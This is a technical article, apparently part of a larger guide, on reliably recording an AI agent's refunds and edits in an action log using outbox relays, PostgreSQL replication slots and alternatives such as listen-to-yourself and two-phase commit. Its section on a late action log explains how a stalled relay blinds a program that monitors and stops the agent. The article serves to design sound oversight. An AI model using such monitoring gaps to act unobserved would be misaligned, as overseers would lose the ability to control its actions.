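In Decodable's post, Morling criticises polling for causing load spikes and prefers the log wherever it is available. *The Transactional Outbox Pattern* describes the same query, run every half second, as light work because its index covers only unsent rows. Neither gives measurements, and the disagreement is probably about volume. The relay above can send at most 100 rows every half second, or 200 a second, which is plenty for a service that writes 10 a second. A service that writes thousands would need several copies of the relay or a much shorter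 interval, and PostgreSQL would have to clean up the old row versions left by two updates per event.

For a small team, the advantage of a polling relay is that its entire state is in a table anyone can query. Log reading used to require a configuration change and a restart of the database server. PostgreSQL 19, released on 19 November 2026 according to TecAdmin's *PostgreSQL 19 Released*, can enable log reading when someone creates the first logical slot.

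### How a relay can skip a row

Some polling relays do without a `published_at` column. They remember the highest number they have sent, called a cursor, and ask for rows above it. This looks simpler, but it can lose events. Suppose transaction A refunds order 1042 and transaction B edits another customer's address:

| Step | Transaction A | Transaction B | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inserts outbox row 100 | | Cursor at 99 |
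| 2 | Still open | Inserts outbox row 101 | Cursor at 99 |
| 3 | Still open | Commits | Cursor at 99 |
| 4 | Still open | | Finds only row 101, publishes it, moves the cursor to 101 |
| 5 | Commits | | Cursor at 101 |
| 6 | | | Asks for rows above 101 and never reads row 100 |

PostgreSQL assigns a row's number at the insert, but other users can see the row only after the transaction commits. On its technology blog, Precision Nutrition (2020) describes losing events 187 and 188 because the transaction with event 189 committed first. According to PostgreSQL's transaction numbers, transaction 10679 created the two lost events and transaction 10680 created event 189. The loss raises no error, and a lag monitor that compares the cursor with the highest row number reports that the relay has caught up.

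A relay that stops at every missing number until it appears would wait forever at some gaps, because PostgreSQL doesn't reuse the number of a transaction that rolled back. *How Postgres sequences issues can impact your messaging guarantees* (Dudycz, 2022) explains that the Marten library waits for a while, then assumes that the gap came from a rollback and fills it with a placeholder event. That assumption can be wrong if a transaction stays open longer than the wait, and Dudycz considers such a mechanism difficult to write.

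A sent flag on each row avoids the problem. The claim query above selects rows whose `published_at` is empty, so it finds row 100 on the next round, however late the row appears. Row 100 goes out after row 101, but neither event is lost.

A relay that must keep a cursor can instead wait for the oldest open transaction. Each outbox row then stores the number of the transaction that wrote it, and the relay reads only rows from transactions older than any still running:

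```sql
SELECT * FROM outbox
 WHERE (transaction_id, seq) > (:last_transaction, :last_seq)
   AND transaction_id < pg_snapshot_xmin(pg_current_snapshot())
 ORDER BY transaction_id, seq
 LIMIT 100;
```

The cursor needs both columns because, with `seq` alone, the relay could publish row 12 from transaction 128, which has finished, and then miss row 11 from transaction 129, which is still open. This method loses no events, but any long transaction that writes to the same server delays every event, even if the transaction never touches the outbox. For example, an hour-long nightly import would delay the action log by an hour.

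Locks can also make rows become visible in number order. Dudycz tried generating gapless numbers from a one-row table, which forces transactions to take turns, and found the slowdown unacceptable for an outbox. A Go library documented on pkg.go.dev takes a similar lock just before inserting the outbox row and holds it until the commit. If each transaction holds the lock for 2 milliseconds, the service can commit at most 500 such transactions a second, which is enough for a support agent but a serious limit for a busy shop.

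Reading the transaction log removes the fault, because the log contains the commits in the order they happened. Among polling relays, those that use a sent flag are the safest, because they don't depend on how long transactions stay open. The previous section's rule, that the cleaning job deletes an agent's row only after finding its `id` in the action log, is a useful second defence because a skipped row stays in the outbox, where its age makes it easy to notice.

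### Keeping the events about one order in sequence

A subscriber rarely needs all events in one global sequence, but it does need the events about order 1042 in the sequence they happened. If a colleague reopens the order after the refund and the two events arrive in reverse, accounting will show the order as refunded while the shop shows it as open. Richardson's *Pattern: Polling publisher* lists event ordering as the main difficulty with polling.

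For a single order, `seq` already matches the sequence of commits, provided every program updates the order before it writes the event. The refund's `UPDATE` locks the order's row until the commit, and its `INSERT` into the outbox runs after the `UPDATE`. A later transaction on the same order has to wait at its own `UPDATE` until the refund has committed, so its outbox row gets a higher `seq`.

Sorting by transaction number can undo this. PostgreSQL assigns that number at a transaction's first write. Suppose transaction 128 edits the customer's address, transaction 129 refunds order 1042 and commits, and 128 then reopens the order. The relay publishes the reopening before the refund, although the refund happened first. Dudycz mentions that his ordering follows the start of transactions and may cause trouble in edge cases, and this is one of them.

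Retries and parallel relays can also swap events. If the refund event fails and has to wait ten seconds, the reopening can overtake it. Two copies of the relay can do the same with two batches. A polling relay can prevent both by leaving a row alone while an earlier unsent row exists for the same order. The claim's `SELECT` needs one more condition for this, with the table named `outbox o` in that query:

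```sql
AND NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM outbox earlier
   WHERE earlier.aggregatetype = o.aggregatetype
     AND earlier.aggregateid = o.aggregateid
     AND earlier.published_at IS NULL
     AND earlier.seq < o.seq)
```

Each batch then includes at most one event per order, which slows down an order with many changes but leaves the others unaffected.

### Why an event can arrive twice

If the relay's machine loses power after Kafka has stored the refund event but before the relay fills in `published_at`, the row still looks unsent, so another copy of the relay publishes the event again once the lease expires. If the relay filled in `published_at` before publishing, a crash between the two steps would lose the event instead. A relay that must not lose events therefore has to publish first and accept repeats, which is called at-least-once delivery.

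The relay can send a message twice even without a crash. If Kafka stores the message but the relay times out before the acknowledgement arrives, the relay treats the attempt as a failure and sends the message again.

The number of repeats depends on how often the relay saves its progress. The polling relay marks each row separately, so a crash usually repeats one message. Kafka Connect saves its position once a minute by default, so at 10 events a second a crash could repeat about 600. Kafka can store messages and position in a single Kafka transaction, and Debezium has an exactly-once mode for PostgreSQL. An entry in Debezium's issue tracker changes the mode's status in Red Hat's documentation from developer preview to technology preview, which is still not general support. Even a finished version would cover only delivery into Kafka, so a subscriber that reads an event, updates its own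 database and crashes before reporting its progress will receive that event again.

### How a subscriber discards repeats

The most direct method is a table of the identifiers already processed, in the subscriber's own database. Accounting would handle the refund like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO seen_events (id) VALUES (:event_id)
  ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING;
-- If this inserted no row, the event is a repeat: stop here.
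INSERT INTO bookings (order_id, amount_cents) VALUES (1042, -8000);
COMMIT;
```

Accounting has to commit the identifier and the booking in the same transaction. If it saved the identifier first and crashed before the booking, it would treat the repeated event as a duplicate and never book the refund. The identifier must be the outbox row's `id` rather than the message's position in the Kafka topic, because a repeated message gets a new position.

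Morling asks how long to keep these identifiers. If the subscriber deletes them too early, a late repeat gets through, and if it never deletes them, the table keeps growing. It should keep each identifier for as long as the message could be sent again. With seven days of rows in the outbox and seven more days of messages in Kafka, that is 14 days, or about 12 million identifiers at 864,000 events a day. The action log keeps every entry anyway, so it needs only a unique constraint on its `id` column.

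Morling prefers a watermark, where the subscriber stores only the highest log position it has processed and discards any event at or below it. This takes almost no space, but it requires events to arrive in order and without losses. An ordinary sequence number won't work because transactions can commit in a different order from their numbers, which also caused the skipped row.

The log position on its own has the same flaw. Suppose transaction A writes its outbox row at position 500, transaction B writes one at 600, and B commits first. PostgreSQL delivers B's event and then A's, each with its row's position. A subscriber whose watermark has reached 600 then discards A's event as a repeat. A safe watermark includes both the commit position and the row position, and the subscriber compares commit positions first.

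Even with a correct watermark, a subscriber can discard new events in two other situations. Copying the data into a newly created PostgreSQL server restarts the log positions from a low value, so every new event seems old until someone resets the watermark. If an operator finds a missing event and resends it, the subscriber rejects it because its position is old. An action log needs this kind of repair, so identifiers are the better choice there.

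Both methods prevent duplicate changes only if the subscriber can commit those changes in the same transaction as the identifier or watermark. A subscriber that crashes after sending an email but before recording the identifier or watermark can send the email again, unless the mail service accepts an idempotency key. Neither method detects a second refund that the agent requested by mistake, because that refund has its own event and identifier.

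### Faults in operation

The common faults leave different signs, and several don't appear on the refund service's own error charts:

| Fault | How it shows | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Polling relay has stopped | The oldest unsent row gets older | Restart it; the table holds everything |
| Log relay has stopped | The slot is inactive and the server's log files grow | Restart it before the disk fills or the slot becomes invalid |
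| Failover without the slot | The relay can't find its slot, or starts a new one with a gap | Compare the outbox with the action log and resend |
| Message that always fails | One row's attempts climb, or the log relay fails at the same position each time | Correct the cause or set the message aside, with an alarm |
| Relay too slow | Delay grows at busy times and shrinks at night | Add capacity or reduce the time per message |

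A stopped log relay endangers the database itself. PostgreSQL keeps every log file that the slot may still need, and these contain the changes to all tables, of which the outbox is a small part. Estuary's *postgresql replication slots* explains that the setting `max_slot_wal_keep_size = -1` puts no limit on this. The disk eventually fills, and then no program can refund anything. Since version 13, administrators have been able to set a limit. morling.dev's *mastering postgres replication slots* uses 50 gigabytes as an example. If the server writes 5 megabytes of log a second, then

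50,000 megabytes ÷ 5 megabytes per second = 10,000 seconds,

or a little under three hours. After that, PostgreSQL invalidates the slot and deletes the old files. The shop stays open, but the relay can't continue from where it stopped. A limit is still the better choice if an alarm goes off well before the relay reaches it and the agent's entries are in an ordinary outbox table, from which someone can resend them.

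RisingWave's *PostgreSQL Replication Slots and Debezium* recommends monitoring how much log each slot retains and treats more than a few gigabytes on a busy system as a sign of lag. Retained log can also grow while the relay is healthy. If the outbox is quiet while other tables are busy, Debezium receives no events to confirm, so the slot doesn't advance. Zalando had runaway log growth of this kind across hundreds of event streams, and sysdesign-wiki's *Zalando — Contributing to Debezium* (2025) reports that the company contributed a setting, `lsn.flush.mode`, to Debezium 3.4. One of its modes lets the database driver confirm progress during quiet periods. Inserting a small row into the outbox every few seconds has a similar effect and also tests the whole path to the action log.

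When a message fails on every attempt, the relay must either hold back later events or deliver them out of sequence. An agent's entry for a large deletion is likely to fail this way, because Kafka by default rejects messages above about one megabyte. A relay that retries this entry forever blocks everything behind it. The polling relay above gives up after ten attempts and leaves the row for a person to handle. With the extra condition on earlier rows, only later events about the same order have to wait.

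The limit of ten attempts has its own danger. The waits between attempts start at 10 seconds and double each time, so the relay gives up after

10 + 20 + 40 + … + 2,560 = 5,110 seconds,

about 85 minutes. If the broker is down for longer than that, the relay stops trying to send healthy events too. A relay that crashes immediately after each claim can use up the ten attempts in less than five minutes without publishing anything. The relay should therefore count an attempt only when the broker has rejected that particular message, and pause without counting when it can't reach the broker.

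To detect a slow relay, arc42 recommends measuring the age of the oldest unsent row and raising an alarm when it exceeds the promised delivery time. A relay's spare capacity determines how quickly it recovers from an outage. If events arrive at 10 a second, 36,000 are waiting after an hour's outage. A relay that can send 200 a second reduces the backlog by 190 a second and catches up in about three minutes. A relay that takes 50 milliseconds per message sends only 20 a second and needs another hour.

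### What happens to the relay when the database fails over

Many teams run a standby server that receives a copy of the primary's transaction log and takes over if the primary fails. A polling relay can easily continue after the switch because its flags are in the outbox table, which the standby also has. If some flags hadn't reached the standby, the only effect is that the relay sends those events again.

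A log relay depends on the replication slot, which PostgreSQL stores in a file on the primary and doesn't copy with the log. After a failover, the new server may have the orders and the outbox but no slot. If the relay creates a new slot, it receives only changes committed from then on and misses those between its last position and the new slot. dbi services calls this problem a silent killer because a database administrator builds the cluster, a data engineer builds the relay, and nobody is responsible for the slot that connects them.

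Whether PostgreSQL can prevent this depends on the version. According to Fastware's *failover slot synchronization in postgresql*, versions 14 and 15 allow no logical slots on a standby, and version 16 allows them but doesn't synchronise them with the primary. Versions 17 and 18 can synchronise them. PostgreSQL 14 received its last update on 12 November 2026, as Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026) reports. From version 17 onwards, protection depends mainly on three settings:

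- The slot needs a failover flag. Debezium's `slot.failover=true` sets it when Debezium creates the slot.
- On the standby, `sync_replication_slots = on` starts a process that copies the positions of such slots at intervals.
- On the primary, `synchronized_standby_slots` names the standbys that must have a change on disk before PostgreSQL hands it to the relay.

Without the third setting, the relay can publish a change that never reached the standby, according to Decodable's *failover replication slots with postgres 17*. After the failover, the action log would list a refund that the new primary doesn't have. A polling relay has no equivalent protection, because it reads any row committed on the primary. To be safe, it needs synchronous replication, in which each commit waits for the standby.

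With this protection, a slow standby also slows the relay, according to *failover slots two years on*, a 2026 assessment. If the standby is down, refunds can continue while the action log receives nothing. The article still recommends the settings for anyone who has both a standby and a log reader.

The copying of slot positions is asynchronous, so PostgreSQL's *Logical Replication Failover* tells administrators to confirm that the slots are ready before switching. This query on the standby shows their state:

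```sql
SELECT slot_name, synced, temporary, invalidation_reason
  FROM pg_replication_slots
 WHERE failover;
```

The relay's slot is ready if it appears in the result, `synced` is true, `temporary` is false and `invalidation_reason` is empty.

Automatic failover software has to make the same check, but older versions of Patroni, a widely used tool, don't. PostgreSQL 19 makes the problem easier to diagnose. It has a column, `slotsync_skip_reason`, that records why a slot failed to synchronise. The manual synchronisation function, which used to leave certain failures unreported, now waits until synchronisation has finished (PostgreSQL, 2026).

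The latest Debezium release in these sources is version 3.6.2, which Cranford (2026), in *Debezium 3.6.2.Final Released*, announced on 1 September. Debezium supports failover slots, and Red Hat's documentation no longer marks `slot.failover` as a preview feature. But Debezium connects to a single host name. When Samsonov (2025), in *Patroni cluster connection with slot failover*, asked on the project's mailing list how this works with a cluster, the reply was that automated failover needs a proxy in front of the servers. Morling's demonstration used one. He stopped the primary, promoted the standby and redirected the proxy, and the Debezium-based connector stopped retrying and resumed running. He did this with a handful of changes and no load, so the test confirms that the mechanism works but provides little evidence of how it would handle a crash under load.

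Recovery isn't always automatic. A user of version 3.0.7 reported in Debezium's issue tracker that after each switch the connector failed and stayed down until it was deleted and recreated. Anyone who recreates a connector should first find out which outbox rows are missing from the action log, since a new connector with a new slot may start after them.

Stopping can be the right behaviour, because a stopped relay raises an alarm. Chris Cranford, who maintains Debezium, explained in *PostgreSQL source connector* (2025), another mailing-list thread, that its recent versions refuse to start if the slot has disappeared or no longer reaches back to the stored position. The setting `offset.mismatch.strategy`, also from Zalando, offers several ways to handle a mismatch between the slot's position and the stored one. For an action log, a team should avoid any strategy that silently resumes from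 the slot when the slot is ahead, because the events in between may be missing from a log that looks complete.

### When the action log runs late

The action log always trails the database by the time the relay takes. Suppose the support agent makes one change every five seconds. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, each entry arrives long before the next change. If the relay stalls for 15 minutes while the agent carries on, then

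900 seconds ÷ 5 seconds per change = 180 changes

are in the database but not in the log. The outbox still has their entries, so the record exists, but anyone who looks only at the log sees an agent that seems to have stopped working.

A program that watches the log and stops the agent, for example after five refunds in a minute, receives no events while the relay is stalled. The small row that a scheduled job adds to the outbox every few seconds lets the program distinguish an idle agent from a stalled relay. If no such row arrives for, say, 60 seconds, the agent runtime can fail closed and refuse further changes until the log catches up. An agent that makes one change every five seconds could make about 12 unobserved changes before the runtime does so. With this rule, a broker outage also stops the agent, which is tolerable for refunds that can wait a few minutes. A limit that the agent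 must never exceed, such as 100 euros per refund, has to be checked before the call, because a refund appears in even a fast log only after it has happened.

A late log can also mislead an operator who is reversing the agent's changes. Suppose the agent changed a customer's address at step 4 and again at step 7, but the log has only step 4 so far. The operator sees that the current address differs from the one set at step 4, concludes that a colleague has edited it since, and leaves the agent's wrong address in place.

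To avoid this, the operator should first stop the agent and wait for its open transactions to finish, then query the outbox for entries from the same run whose `id` is not yet in the action log. Together, these entries and the action log give the complete list of steps, which the operator can then reverse, starting with the latest.

If the service deletes its outbox rows immediately or writes them only to the transaction log, the operator has no table to query and has to write a marker event after the agent has stopped, then wait for it to reach the action log. Kafka keeps order only within a partition, so each partition needs its own marker, and the list of actions is complete only when all the markers have arrived.

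## Writing the event first, and other alternatives to the outbox

With an outbox, the action log is always updated after the database. The listen-to-yourself pattern reverses this order. The refund service publishes its event first, and changes order 1042 only when the broker delivers that event back to it. Oded Shopen's *Listen to Yourself* presents the idea as a design pattern for event-driven microservices. Waldron's *The Listen to Yourself Pattern* explains it with a fitness tracker that uploads step counts and heart rates. The service publishes a `DeviceSynced` event and replies at once, so the user can disconnect. A separate process in the same service later receives the event, does the slow analysis and updates the database. The request handler writes only to the broker and the later process writes only to the database, so neither makes a dual write.

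### The refund, step by step

1. The agent runtime asks the refund service to refund order 1042 and includes the action identifier `act-5521`.
2. The service reads the order and checks that it is `paid` and that 80 euros is within the agent's limit.
3. It publishes `OrderRefunded` and waits for the broker to acknowledge the event.
4. It replies to the runtime that the refund succeeded.
5. The service's own subscriber receives the event and sets the row to `refunded`. In the same transaction it saves the event's `id`, as accounting does to recognise repeats.
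6. The subscriber reports to the broker how far it has read.

Accounting and the action log receive the same event, and may do so before or after step 5.

| Moment of the crash | Row for order 1042 | Event at the broker | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the broker has the event | `paid` | none | The call fails and nothing has changed |
| After the broker has the event, before the reply | `paid` | present | The refund goes through after the restart, but the runtime saw a failed call |
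| After the reply, before the row changes | `paid` | present | The subscriber reads the event after the restart and updates the row |
| After the row changes, before the subscriber reports its position | `refunded` | present | The event arrives again and the subscriber discards it |

With the simple publish-then-commit order, a crash after publishing permanently leaves an event without a matching change, because nothing retries the update. Here, the subscriber resumes from its last reported position, so the mismatch lasts only until it is back. CodeOpinion's *Listen to yourself pattern*, a critique of the approach, accepts this point and adds that message brokers generally offer many ways to handle failures and reprocess messages.

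If a crash occurs before the reply, the runtime may repeat the failed call. If the service then gives the new event a new `id`, accounting books 80 euros twice. The service should therefore use `act-5521` as the event's `id`, which makes it an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a receiver carry out a request at most once however often it arrives.

### What a stale read does to an agent

Between steps 4 and 5, the service has confirmed a refund that its own database doesn't contain. In Decodable's post, Morling calls this the pattern's main drawback, because a user who has just booked an appointment may not find it in the list. Waldron points out that other services can also find the data missing if they request details as soon as they receive the event. Apache Kafka's *KIP-939*, a proposal to let Kafka take part in transactions with other systems, calls reading one's own writes a hard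 requirement for many, perhaps most, uses.

A person who sees an old status will probably refresh the page. An agent with instructions to check its work may refund the order again. Suppose a deployment has stopped the service's subscriber for 20 seconds:

| Time | What the agent does | Events at the broker | Row for order 1042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Requests the refund as `act-5521` | one | `paid` |
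| 1 s | Receives the reply that the refund succeeded | one | `paid` |
| 4 s | Reads the order to check | one | `paid` |
| 7 s | Decides that the refund failed and requests it again as `act-5522` | two | `paid` |
| 20 s | Has moved on to another ticket | two | `refunded` |

When the subscriber returns, it applies the event for `act-5521`. The event for `act-5522` then changes nothing, because the `UPDATE` matches only an order that is still `paid`. The row ends up correct, which makes the fault hard to notice. But accounting has booked two refunds, and if the program that pays customers also subscribes to `OrderRefunded`, the customer receives 160 euros. The idempotency key doesn't help, since the model made a new tool call with a new identifier. The service's check in step 2 doesn't help either, because it reads the same outdated row as the agent.

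Pakhomov and colleagues showed that a false failure message can make a model repeat a write. A stale read also falsely indicates that a write failed, and it comes from a check that the agent can normally trust. Their experiment didn't include stale reads, so it doesn't measure how often they lead to repeated writes.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. A healthy subscriber may lag by a few milliseconds, while a model takes seconds to choose its next call, so the agent nearly always reads the new status. Stale reads cluster when the subscriber stops. At 10 refunds a second, a 20-second pause leaves 200 orders with an old status.

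The simplest remedy is a more accurate reply. The service can report that it has accepted the refund but not yet applied it, and offer a tool that looks up the state of `act-5521`. This relies on the model to interpret the reply correctly and wait.

The service can instead delay its reply until the subscriber has saved `act-5521`. The agent then reads the new status, but the reply is slower, and if the wait times out, the runtime cannot determine from the reply whether `act-5521` was saved.

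A stricter method compares positions in the topic. Kafka acknowledges each message with its partition and its offset, which is its number within that partition. KIP-939 describes how a subscriber can save the offset it has reached in the same database transaction as the data. Suppose the refund event has offset 5,210 and the subscriber has reached 5,195. The tool that reads orders can compare the two numbers and return "not current yet" instead of `paid`. The runtime, rather than the model, should attach the offset to later reads. This is the best remedy for an agent, but it fails if the agent can also query the database directly.

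### Checks on data that may be out of date

The stale row can also let through requests that the service's own rules forbid. Suppose a customer has 100 euros of store credit, and the model requests two payouts of 80 euros in one turn, which the runtime carries out in parallel. Both checks find 100 euros, so the service publishes both events. The subscriber applies one payout, which leaves 20 euros, and then receives an event for another 80, which the balance can't cover. If the service wrote to the database first, the second transaction would wait for the first to release its lock and then find only 20 euros, so the service would refuse the second payout.

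Uniqueness checks have the same weakness. Two requests can each find that nobody has registered an email address, and each publish an `AccountCreated` event for it. In a service that writes to its database first, a unique constraint would reject the second request, but here it takes effect only after both events are public. Morling lists enforcing such constraints among the tasks that are trivial with a database but challenging with this pattern.

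Waldron advises validating the request before publishing the event, while the caller is still connected, and accepts that this slows the reply. But the validation must not write to the database, because that write and the event would be a dual write. If the service reserved 80 euros of credit and then crashed before publishing, the credit would stay blocked, with no event recording why.

Sending all events about one customer to the same partition lets the subscriber decide on them one at a time, using current data. Its decisions are then correct, but it makes them after the events are published.

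### Events that prove invalid

CodeOpinion's main objection is that a service publishing `OrderPlaced` before any order exists has only expressed an intention, which makes the message a command (a request to do something) rather than an event. Renaming it `PlaceOrderRequested` fixes the wording, but other subscribers can still act on it before the service that published it does, because a broker doesn't make one subscriber wait for another.

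In the shop, accounting might book the 80 euros and the warehouse cancel a parcel before the refund service detects that a colleague had already refunded the order. By then the agent has received its success message and may have written to the customer.

Two separate topics solve most of this. The service publishes `RefundRequested` to a topic that only its own subscriber and the action log read. Once the subscriber has decided, it publishes either `OrderRefunded` or `RefundRejected` to the second topic, for everyone else. The subscriber can commit the row, publish the result and only then report its position in the first topic. If it crashes in between, it receives the request again and publishes the result again. Waldron warns that publishing an event together with the database update brings back the dual write, which is true of a subscriber that tries only once. Red Hat considers committing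 first and retrying the whole operation a pretty good option where a team controls the receiving services and can make them ignore repeats.

When a request is retried, the order is already `refunded`, so the `UPDATE` matches no row. A subscriber that treats this as a rejection would publish `RefundRejected` for a refund that succeeded. To prevent this, the subscriber has to save its decision with the request's identifier in the first transaction, and publish the saved decision whenever the request arrives again.

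With these changes, the pattern closely resembles the queued requests that Gray described, with Kafka as the queue. Other services no longer act on refunds that never happened, but the agent can still read an old status.

### Where listening to yourself fits

With this pattern, the caller gets a quick answer even if the work takes minutes. The service can keep accepting requests during a database outage if it doesn't need the checks in step 2. The broker holds the refunds until the database returns. According to Morling, the pattern matches the outbox in availability and in consistency between services, and Kafka can write to an internal topic and a public one in a single Kafka transaction.

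For an agent's action log, the request at the broker is a durable record made before the change, which meets the requirement that no effect occur without an earlier or simultaneous record. The later result adds the outcome to that record. LogAct, described in the next section, also logs an agent's action before running it.

Even so, those who have examined the pattern are cautious about it. Morling doesn't recommend it, because it is inherently complex. CodeOpinion would choose an outbox, a fallback or a workflow engine instead in most cases. Waldron teaches it as a useful way to cut the time a caller waits, but suggests another approach if others need to read the data immediately. None of them offers measurements, but the order of the steps is enough to show that a read can be stale.

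Agents often read data right after changing it, so the pattern is a poor choice for refunds. It suits a job such as recalculating the prices of 50,000 products, where the service could only reply "accepted" immediately anyway.

### Event sourcing makes the event the change

Event sourcing looks similar because it also starts with an event. In listen to yourself, the `orders` table holds the official state and the event leads to a change in it. With event sourcing, the stored events are the official state, and appending one is the change itself. Order 1042 might consist of `OrderPlaced`, `OrderPaid` and `OrderRefunded`, and the service works out the current status by going through them in sequence. A refund is a single insert:

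```sql
INSERT INTO order_events (order_id, version, type, payload)
VALUES (1042, 3, 'OrderRefunded',
        '{"amountCents": 8000, "actionId": "act-5521"}');
```

If `order_id` and `version` together form the table's primary key, two agents cannot both add version 3 of the same order. The slower insert fails, and its service has to read the order again, find the refund and stop. The service therefore checks its rules before the event becomes official. Morling also uses the term event sourcing for services that build their tables from a Kafka topic, but Kafka's ordinary producer has no such conditional write.

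Other services can subscribe to the event store, so Red Hat describes it as both storage and a communication layer. The store also suits an action log because no event overwrites another, and anyone can reconstruct the order as it was before the agent's change. The drawbacks Red Hat lists include an unfamiliar programming style, the work of reconstructing state and the need for specialised data stores. Many teams also build ordinary tables from the events for faster queries, and an agent that reads those tables can again see an old status. Rewriting an existing shop this way just to avoid a dual write would be excessive.

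### Two-phase commit and the state of KIP-939

Two-phase commit extends one transaction across several systems. A coordinator first tells each system to prepare. A system that replies that it is ready must still be able to either commit or abort, even after a crash, and it waits for the decision. Once every system has replied that it is ready, the coordinator records the decision to commit and sends it to them. If any system replies that it cannot prepare, or does not reply, the coordinator aborts the transaction everywhere.

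A system that has promised to commit is in doubt until it learns the decision, and it must keep its locks until then. If the coordinator fails during that time, nobody can edit order 1042 until the coordinator recovers. Red Hat also lists limited scalability, the small number of databases and brokers that support the protocol, and the difficulty of running exactly one coordinator in a cloud environment where machines are added and removed. Payment providers and mail servers normally have no prepare step, so the protocol can't cover the payment or the customer's email.

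Morling's main objection is availability. An outbox needs only the database to accept a refund, whereas two-phase commit needs the broker too. If each is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, then

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998,

which means about 86 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month instead of 43. The calculation leaves out failures of the coordinator.

Brokers such as Apache ActiveMQ already support two-phase commit. Kafka has its own transactions, but it breaks the promise to wait in two situations. A restarting client automatically aborts its unfinished transaction, and Kafka aborts any transaction that exceeds a time limit, by default 15 minutes. KIP-939 would remove both obstacles for approved clients. The refund would then go as follows:

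1. The service opens a database transaction and a Kafka transaction, and sends the event to Kafka.
2. It prepares the Kafka transaction and receives a short text that identifies it.
3. It updates the order and saves this text in the database.
4. It commits the database transaction, and then the Kafka transaction.

After a crash, the service reads the saved text and gives it to Kafka. If the text matches the waiting transaction, the database must have committed, so Kafka commits as well. If the database rolled back, the saved text is still from an earlier transaction, so Kafka aborts. The service needs no separate coordinator because the database records whether the transaction committed.

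Subscribers that read only committed messages can't read past a waiting transaction in its partition, even if later messages there are already committed. One refund service that crashes and stays down could therefore hold up events about many other orders. The proposal lets an administrator force such a transaction to abort, but if the database has already committed the refund, that refund will have no event. Subscribers also need to be set to read only committed messages, because by default Kafka lets them read messages from transactions that may still abort.

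Kafka's developers have accepted KIP-939, but its release has slipped repeatedly. They had added the new functions to the client library, but Reddy (2025), in *KAFKA-19414*, removed them from version 4.1 in June 2025. That December, Liu and Reddy (2025), in *KAFKA-19414*, removed them from version 4.2 as well, to keep them out "until KIP-939 is ready to use". In a May 2026 message quoted by PoAn (2026), release manager Omnia Ibrahim noted that the proposal was marked for version 4.4.0 but had several unresolved tasks. The plan for that version in Apache Kafka's *Release Dates* doesn't include KIP-939, although such plans aren't binding. Version 4.4.0 came out on 22 October 2026, according to Apache Kafka's *Downloads*, and Maison (2026), in *Kafka Monthly Digest*, reported in early November that 4.5.0 was in progress. A team that wants to rely on KIP-939 should first check that its client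 and broker versions officially support it.

If the shop owns both systems, it may be able to avoid the protocol. Red Hat describes a modular monolith, in which two services become parts of one program with one database. An ordinary transaction could then change the order and book the refund in accounting. However, the shop has to deploy both parts together, and a fault in one can bring down the other.

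### Capturing changes from the business tables

Change data capture can read the `orders` table itself instead of an outbox. The refund service then needs no new code and writes no additional rows. The relay also picks up changes that bypass the service, such as a manual correction or an agent's SQL `UPDATE`.

But the relay can read only that a column went from `paid` to `refunded`, not which agent changed it or why. PostgreSQL also doesn't log the complete old row on an update or delete by default. To get the earlier values, which a reversal needs, a team has to set `REPLICA IDENTITY FULL` on each table, which makes the transaction log larger. The service can also write the action identifier to the log with `pg_logical_emit_message`, in the same transaction as the change, so that a later program can match the two by transaction number. This works well, but it requires changing the service,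 which loses some of the advantage of this approach.

Morling worries that the events expose the service's internal tables. If a developer renames a column, accounting may stop working. He suggests placing a stream processor such as Apache Flink between the tables and the subscribers to turn raw changes into events with a stable format. It can be hard to tell when such an event is complete. If a refund changes the order and two line items, the processor receives three changes and must wait for all of them before it publishes one `OrderRefunded`. An outbox avoids this wait because one row already describes the whole refund.

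### Dapr's internal topic and marker

Dapr is a runtime that gives applications a common interface to many databases and brokers. Its version of the outbox also contacts the broker first, but it withholds the public event until the change is in the database. Ibryam (2025), in *How Dapr Outbox Eliminates Dual Writes in Distributed Applications*, who also wrote Red Hat's comparison, describes the sequence:

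1. The application asks Dapr to save the changed order.
2. Dapr publishes a message with a unique identifier to an internal topic.
3. In one database transaction, it saves the order and a small marker with the same identifier.
4. It reports success to the application.
5. A background process receives the internal message and looks for the marker.
6. If it finds the marker, it publishes the event to the public topic and deletes the marker.

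If Dapr crashes between steps 2 and 3, the internal message has no marker and no public event follows. If it crashes after step 3, the broker still has the message, and another copy of Dapr can finish the remaining steps. If deleting the marker fails, the event may go out twice.

The background process can also look for the marker before the transaction commits. By default it keeps trying for 10 seconds and then leaves the message unacknowledged, so that the broker may deliver it again. The `outboxDiscardWhenMissingState` setting makes Dapr discard the message instead. Ibryam warns that this gives up guaranteed delivery. For example, if another transaction holds a lock on order 1042 for 15 seconds, Dapr could discard the message and then commit the refund. The refund would then have no event, so an action log shouldn't use this setting.

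Dapr works with dozens of databases and brokers, and developers don't have to build an outbox table or a relay. Its main drawback is that the database and the broker both have to be running, because Dapr rejects the whole request if it can't publish the internal message. Morling also counts two messages per event, plus a database lookup and deletion, and sees no clear advantage. Ibryam describes using the feature to create and update data, so a team whose agent can delete records should test whether deletions produce events.

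### Durable execution and agent loops

The approaches so far connect one change to one event. A refund also involves a payment and an email, and a crash can interrupt it at any point. Durable execution frameworks such as Temporal, Restate and DBOS Transact handle the whole sequence. The developer writes the refund as a program, called a workflow, and the framework saves the result of each step. After a crash, the framework runs the program again but uses the saved results for finished steps, so the program continues from the first unfinished one.

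A gap remains if the framework saves the result separately from the step's effect. When a step updates the order and the process dies before the framework has saved the result, the step runs again. DBOS's *Transactional Outbox* shows how to close this gap for database changes:

```python
@DBOS.transaction()
def mark_refunded(order_id):
    ...   # changes the row; DBOS saves its checkpoint in the same transaction

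@DBOS.step()
def publish_event(order_id):
    ...   # may run more than once

@DBOS.workflow()
def refund(order_id):
    mark_refunded(order_id)
    publish_event(order_id)
```

The checkpoint records that a step has finished. One commit covers both the row and the checkpoint, so a crash leaves either both or neither. If both exist, DBOS skips `mark_refunded` on restart and goes on to publish the event. The checkpoint serves as the outbox row, and the unfinished workflow serves as the relay. `publish_event` doesn't share a commit with its checkpoint, so if the process dies after the broker receives the event but before DBOS saves the checkpoint, the event goes out again, as it would with an outbox.

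DBOS calls such workflows atomic, but the word has a weaker meaning here than in a database. Other programs can see the order as `refunded` while the event is still missing. If the broker rejects the event every time, the workflow never finishes and the row stays changed. DBOS does say it assumes that enough retries will deliver the message.

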